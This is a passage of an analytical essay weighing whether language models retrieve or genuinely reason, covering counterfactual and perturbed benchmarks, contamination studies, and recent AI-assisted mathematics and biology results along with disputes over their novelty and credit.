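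Reasoning models have greatly raised accuracy on rare tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran part of their earlier study on o1-preview. The model made acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4, and from first letters with 100% accuracy. Its scores on the common and rare versions were similar for all five kinds of task tested.

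Some of this similarity arose because the tasks were too easy for o1-preview. When every word in a list began with "i", so it had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded likely sentences about equally well from ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13, but did worse at 12 when the sentences were less likely. It also wrote far more intermediate text for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than for the common ones, though not for the other three kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more when it solved disguised planning problems. An unfamiliar task often makes these models write more without making them fail.

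Accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues point out that o1 was probably also trained to predict the next word, and that its hidden chain of thought may favour likely text at each step.

GPT-4 had to answer immediately while o1-preview could write out its working, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Writing out the working probably does not explain the whole improvement, since GPT-4 averaged only 32% on ciphers when it could do so, although that test used single words and nonsense strings instead of sentences. Disguised planning problems show a similar improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview.

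These results rule out retrieval of whole answers for the rare tasks, but not retrieval of procedures. To make an acronym from second letters, a model can use the ordinary procedure and change "first" to "second". A shift of 12 needs the same counting as a shift of 13. The rare versions therefore test whether a model can apply a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar setting, which is easier than finding a procedure absent from its training data.

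## Performance on altered and recombined problems

In base 9, 37 + 48 is 86. The digits run from 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column is 7 + 8, or fifteen, which is one nine and six ones, so it leaves 6 and carries 1. The left-hand column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Someone who can carry needs only a short explanation to do this, but a model that had stored base-10 sums, or averaged their answers, would still give 85.

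In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks in this way and tried to keep the reasoning the same. They expected a model with a general method to do about equally well on both versions. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rules | GPT-4 | Changed rules | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | 98.2% | Base 9 | 38.6% |
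| Work out what a Python program returns | Lists numbered from 0 | 73.5% | Lists numbered from 1 | 24.8% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Mostly true premises | 98.8% | Premises that violate common sense | 82.7% |
| Give objects' coordinates from compass directions | Normal compass | 98.0% | Compass turned by 180° | 9.0% |

Misunderstanding the new rules explains little of GPT-4's poorer performance on altered problems. When Wu and colleagues asked it for the next number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time, and it always stated the turned compass directions correctly. Its errors on the compass task don't reflect a general limit of language models, because Google's PaLM-2 scored 91% on the turned compass.

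Base 9 might be inherently harder than base 10, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, since its sums tend to have more digits. Comparing it with base 8 largely avoids this problem, because base 8 is even further from base 10 but more common in text, since programmers use it. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 got 97.3% of sums right in base 8 and 48.1% in base 9. With 16 examples, it got 99.9% and 88.4%. Familiarity clearly matters, as it did with ciphers, but retrieving whole sums would not produce 88.4% accuracy in a base people hardly ever use.

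As sums got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 (to 83.4% at four digits) than in base 9 (to 14.6%). Wu and colleagues also see this as a sign of memorisation, but it is weak evidence, because a solver that makes few mistakes per column will lose accuracy slowly whether or not it has memorised anything. If GPT-4's errors in each column were independent, its four-digit accuracy would be roughly the square of its two-digit accuracy. That gives 14.9% in base 9, almost exactly the actual score, and 96.4% in base 10, well above the actual 83.4%.

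### New names and numbers

A milder change alters only a problem's surface details and keeps its rules. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, replaced their names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 new versions of each. They also made versions with extra clauses that added to the calculation, and others with a clause meant to be irrelevant. The table shows five of the 25 models they tested.

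| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. But the drops in the second column of scores are small, and the score on the original problems comes from only 100 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would score between about 82% and 94% on most random sets of 100 questions.

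*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, uses the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as an example of statistical mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, and the critics argued that the test should allow for uncertainty in the scores on both the original and the altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that their results are not significant if it does. They reply that a true reasoner who can solve one version of a problem should solve every version, and that Gemma 2 9B did not, even when only the names changed. This shows that the model is inconsistent, but an imperfect general procedure would be inconsistent too. Mirzadeh and colleagues think people would vary extremely little on such simple problems, but they did not test any people.

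Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models. They used a statistical model that gives each problem its own difficulty, because the new versions come from the same 100 problems as the originals. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contain larger numbers, and after accounting for this, the change remained significant for four of the eight.

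When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, or asked for a Python function instead of a written answer, the drop in accuracy on altered problems was no longer statistically significant in most cases. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. The other models could still have a small drop, since 100 original problems are too few to reveal one. But the results show that the earlier study gave much weaker support for its general conclusion than its wide reach suggests.

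The scores on the new versions are better evidence about retrieval than the drops are. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of these problems, and stored answers would not have helped because the numbers had changed. But a model could still retrieve the solution steps, which were the same, and insert the new numbers. As with the renamed Blocks World problems, success rules out dependence on the wording but not retrieval by structure.

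### Five small kiwis

Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models did this because similar remarks in their training data called for subtraction. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, helped some of the weaker models a good deal but not the stronger ones.

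School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, however, so a solver might reasonably guess that the small kiwis shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant. Only 117 problems passed. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

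This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, particularly because both tests included GPT-4o. However, a language model judged which clauses were clearly irrelevant, so the filter may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. With a second model as judge, the filter kept about three times as many problems and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but that model could have the same bias.

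Some of the original failures were also plain mistakes. One problem gave the prices of some school supplies, asked what Liam should pay now, and added that prices had been 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, although a careful reader would not find the problem ambiguous.

### Matching pieces of a solution

Recombination tests check whether a model can combine familiar steps in a new way. To multiply 7 by 49 on paper, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such a solution as a graph, with a node for every number and arrows from the numbers a step uses to the number it produces. The piece of the graph that leads to 34 also occurs in the solution of 7 × 149. The paper claims that transformers solve new problems by matching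 pieces like this one to pieces seen in training, without learning the rules that connect them.

To test the claim, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out solution steps did not fix this. Continuing for 420,000 training steps in the hope of grokking, at a cost of $50,000, did not fix it either. Pieces of the correct solution had occurred in the training data significantly more often for problems their models got right than for those they got wrong.

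That correlation fits the claim, but common pieces may also be easier, for example because they involve no carrying. The claim is also incomplete without the size of the pieces. A model that can match single steps and join them in any order has the schoolbook algorithm, like the child who adds from memorised one-digit sums, but one that can match only large pieces will fail whenever a problem arranges the steps in a new way. GPT-3's failure on longer numbers suggests that it depended on fairly large pieces.

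The errors in the models' written steps give mixed evidence about whether they follow the procedure. Steps that went wrong because of an earlier mistake were usually more common than fresh mistakes, as one would expect from someone who knows the procedure but slips. But on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the steps, so those answers can't have depended on getting every step right.

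Dziri and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that small errors compound, for example when a model decodes a cipher letter by letter. If a solver gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. As they note, the argument applies to any good but imperfect solver, so it cannot show that a model matches pieces instead of following rules. The argument also assumes that the solver rarely recovers from a mistake, but a model with room to write out its steps can check them.

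How soon accuracy collapses depends on the error rate per step, ε, which training can reduce. In 2023, GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right when given no examples. Two years later, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for moving lift passengers. If errors are independent, a model needs an ε of about 0.04% to have a 50% chance of producing such a plan. Because the plan was repetitive, it is weaker evidence about new arrangements than about long ones, but it counts against the advice in *Faith and Fate* to use transformers only where a few steps are enough.

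### A neuron for answers near five

A model could also calculate without storing whole answers or following one general algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports that several flawed mechanisms, which it calls a "bag of heuristics", contribute to each answer. It classifies individual neurons by the results they respond to, and labels one as responding to results between 4 and 6. The number tokens this neuron promotes most are 5, 005 and 05, followed by apparently unrelated ones such as 948.

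Rules this crude can still combine to produce a correct answer. Suppose one group of neurons promotes every answer from 80 to 89, and another promotes every answer that ends in 5. Neither group alone can identify the answer to 37 + 48, but 85 is the only number that both promote. Unlike a store of answers, a model with such rules would do well on sums that never occurred in training, as long as the rules covered their range. It would fail on much larger numbers, which a general algorithm could handle.

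Heuristics learned from base-10 sums should also transfer badly to base 9. A rule that links 7 + 8 with answers ending in 5 would push the model towards 85 when the correct base-9 answer is 86. GPT-4's score of 23.4% on base-9 sums without written steps is consistent with this, but approximate retrieval would also lead to a low score. A model that writes out its steps can apply its heuristics to one column at a time, so they need not limit it to short sums.

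### Training models from scratch

Outsiders don't know exactly what GPT-4 trained on, so they can only guess how far base 9 is from its training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training language models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where the researchers control all the data. They test the models on problems that differ from the training data in task, length or format. For a model trained on addition, comparable changes would be a subtraction, a sum with longer numbers, and the same sum written in words. The researchers report that step-by-step reasoning becomes "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and hypothesise that the models produce steps resembling those in their training data.

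The control is valuable because it rules out leaked answers as an explanation for success. The experiments show that a network can learn to write plausible steps without learning a method that works elsewhere. It is much less certain that large language models do the same. If a network sees sums only in one format and at one length, a narrow rule fits its data as well as a general one, so training does not favour the general one. A large model's training data contain arithmetic in many formats, lengths and bases. Storing a separate rule for each would use up limited capacity, which favours rules that cover several cases.

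Some findings from small models have carried over to larger ones, such as the order in which they learn n-gram statistics. But new training methods can make earlier findings obsolete, as happened with GPT-4's failures on rare ciphers. Dziri and colleagues' results on length with GPT-3 match those from small models, but GPT-3 is also an old model. The best way to test whether the small-model results hold for larger models would be to repeat the controlled experiment with larger models and more varied training data, and see whether the distance from the training data at which they fail grows. If that distance stayed the same across a wide range, the conclusion about large models would be much stronger.

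### Near-copies in the training data

Changing a problem's wording doesn't guarantee that it is new. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that matched benchmark problems in content but not in wording. They found near-equivalents of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and of every test problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Standard contamination checks miss such items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also finds inexact matches, and lists 36 benchmark items that only the inexact search flagged, though such matches still need checking by hand.

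Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on near-equivalents of some problems in a benchmark and tested them on other problems from the same benchmark. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments, and by 10 to 11 points when near-equivalents were about as common as in real training data. The gain varied between benchmarks, and most of it did not carry over to other benchmarks that test similar skills.

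The models improved on problems whose near-equivalents they had not trained on, so they had not simply stored the answers. But their general programming and mathematical ability had not improved much. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, and it is close to what we would expect from interpolation in a learned space. A rising benchmark score can therefore mislead critics into suspecting memorised answers and supporters into seeing a general skill that the model doesn't have.

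Keeping test problems secret, as ARC Prize does with some of its games, keeps exact copies out of training data, but developers can still generate near-equivalents and train on those. The altered versions in *GSM-Symbolic* are near-equivalents of published problems by design. Wu and colleagues say they can never be certain how rare their changed rules are in training data.

A model's average error on new text is an even weaker guide. Two models could be identical except that one has a general procedure for adding numbers of any length and the other guesses whenever a number has more than seven digits. If the test text contains no sums with such long numbers, the two models' test losses are equal. If one token in a million belongs to the answer to such a sum, and the second model's loss on those tokens is 10 nats higher, its average loss is only 0.00001 nats higher, a difference researchers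 would hardly notice.

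## New mathematics and science as a test of retrieval

If a model solves a problem whose solution nobody has written down, it cannot have retrieved the whole solution. But it is hard to establish that nobody has written one down. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems on a website, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

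This was useful retrieval that OpenAI's staff presented as discovery. People noticed the mistake quickly because GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. If it had written out the proofs without naming a source, a reader could not have told whether it had worked them out or rebuilt them from its training data.

### Later Erdős problems

Scientific American reports that AI tools later helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved. Most of this help was literature search, but in many cases models combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions.

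The mathematician Terence Tao called the solution of problem 728 a milestone. An AI system had solved it more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt. As far as Tao knew, nobody had published the result before, whereas in most earlier cases someone had later found a published solution. The literature did contain similar results with similar proofs.

Tao also warned that a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. According to The Decoder, he estimates that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. A model that solves a neglected problem has produced something new, but perhaps only by applying a standard method that nobody had tried on it.

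In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The conjecture was well known, so neglect can't explain the result. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that this time OpenAI published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

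Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Bloom chose 68 problems, all unsolved as of August 2026, that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of mathematics papers. A problem counted as solved only if the model proved or disproved it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

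A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which raised its total to five. The table covers all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
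| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra did far better on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of unpublished research-level problems with known answers, scoring 97.6% according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Keeping the problems unpublished stops a model from memorising their answers, but it may still have read about the methods that solve them. The people who wrote the problems also had to be able to solve them, usually with published techniques. A model that stored those techniques, recognised which ones a problem needed and combined them correctly could score very highly without inventing any.

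The drop from 97.6% to 3% is what we would expect of such a model, because nobody has yet solved open problems with known techniques. But open problems are also harder for any solver, and Epoch AI's test also required a Lean proof, which can add enormously to the work. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

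### What the Lean certificates cover

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed.

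Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. A Lean proof establishes that its formal statement is true, but not that the statement matches the original problem or that the proof is new. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. They consider a mismatch unlikely for one of the most striking results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, whose formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check for this result.

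The results without Lean proofs are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Human checking has barely begun, and the mathematician Henry Wilton, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), expects it to take months.

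In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that an independent check by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters for judging novelty as well as correctness, because experts look for borrowed ideas in the paper, while the Lean code may verify a different argument.

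### Known techniques in new combinations

Even if most of these proofs are correct and previously unpublished, a defender of a deflationary model can reply that the system recombined known techniques, and there is good evidence that it often did. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by Astra. One showed that some groups, a type of algebraic structure, lack a property called soficity. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Another result, on packing balls in very high dimensions, relied on an argument from a 2016 paper that OpenAI had not properly credited.

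Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, saw something similar in an OpenAI proof about playing many copies of a quantum game at once. In 2016 he had proved that the chance of winning them all falls at least polynomially as the number of copies grows, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI's proof starts where his paper stopped and adds tricks that specialists in other fields probably know.

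These cases rule out retrieval of a whole solution but fit retrieval of its parts. As with the matched pieces in *Faith and Fate*, anyone who explains them this way has to specify how large the parts are. If a part can be a single step, the explanation fits every possible Lean proof. If the parts are whole arguments from papers, the explanation is substantive but leaves out how the model chose them. A field with 100,000 papers has about five billion pairs, and very few would solve any given problem. The model also has to adapt two arguments that their authors never meant to fit together.

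A proof built on a method that experts cannot trace to earlier work would be evidence against recombination of large parts. The zeta result may come closest, since its paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by eliminating other numbers. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on mathematics written before a method appeared, then give it problems that require that method.

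Human mathematicians also do much of their work by recombination. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers about as different as possible, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". If reusing the trick in unexpected places counts as research when Sauer does it, the reuse alone can't show that the model is unable to do research.

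### Many attempts and a checker

Another deflationary reply is that the model makes many guesses and a verifier discards the bad ones. A correct proof selected this way is little evidence of how reliable the model is, and the same is true of the plans that Kambhampati's verifiers accept.

A verifier's usefulness depends on the quality of the guesses it checks. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct choices, each from ten plausible options. Random guessing would succeed once in 10^50 attempts, too rarely for any verifier to help. If the model makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it will get all 50 right about once in 200 attempts, which is often enough for a model with a verifier to be useful in mathematics. The search reply explains how a success rate of one in 200 is enough to solve the problem, but not how the model came to be right 90% of the time.

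The reply would be weaker if a model succeeded on nearly every attempt, or without a verifier. Epoch AI's results are mixed. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, which lucky guessing would not produce. But a single attempt can last many hours, long enough for the model to try and discard many ideas. The five solutions also came from more than $220,000 worth of attempts, most of them failures on other problems.

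Nearly all the results in OpenAI's October release came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, though the zeta result was an exception. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. If a finished proof had 20,000 tokens, that would be enough for between 50 and 1,000 drafts. So the model may have searched a good deal, but only through a tiny fraction of the possible proofs.

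Mathematicians also try ideas that fail, and colleagues and referees catch some of their mistakes. The search reply therefore applies to them too, although a person tries far fewer ideas and puts much more effort into each one.

### Choosing what to announce

People at AI companies choose which problems to set and which results to publish. When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Such selection can make a model look far more reliable than it is, but it doesn't explain how the model produced correct proofs.

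The remedy is for outsiders to choose the problems in advance and report every attempt. The First Proof challenge was an early example, in which experts set ten research problems and gave AI systems a week to solve them. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, took the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Later results make that February assessment look dated. Epoch AI's test also meets this standard, and so do Astra's two solutions, since they came from a published list with one attempt per problem.

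Selection affects the record of human research at least as much. Journals print proofs but not the years spent on failed approaches, so nobody knows what share of serious human attempts succeed. In Epoch AI's test, selection worked against people, because Bloom included only problems that people had not solved.

### An enzyme system that two groups found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's biologists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual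 reverse transcriptase. Similar repeats mark CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the system for four years without publishing, and that for three of those years they had regularly used Claude and shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established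 evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a similar dispute after the Navier–Stokes announcement, which raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

Checking the literature would not have been enough here, because a model might have learned the finding from an unpublished source that no outsider can search, and the result could then be approximate retrieval. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude could not have retrieved Mestre's finding from those conversations, and the two groups probably reached it independently. Anyone who examines the right sequences can find the pattern, so the agreement between the groups is weak evidence of copying. A shared mistake, like the design error that Howard says Claude's compiler took from LLVM, would be much stronger evidence.

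Each of the three deflationary replies describes part of what happened, even if nothing leaked. Looking for repeats beside a gene is a known technique, the agents sifted through thousands of candidates, and scientists set the direction and ran the laboratory experiments. A human team would probably have worked in much the same way, and Anthropic estimates that such an analysis would take them weeks or months.

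Two kinds of evidence could help settle whether Claude already had the finding. The logs might show whether the agents picked out this enzyme because of something in the sequences or favoured it from the start without giving a reason. Like any intermediate text, though, the logs would not be conclusive. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first shared the findings. If that model found the system, it would show that a model can do so without having seen the findings. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model is also weaker.
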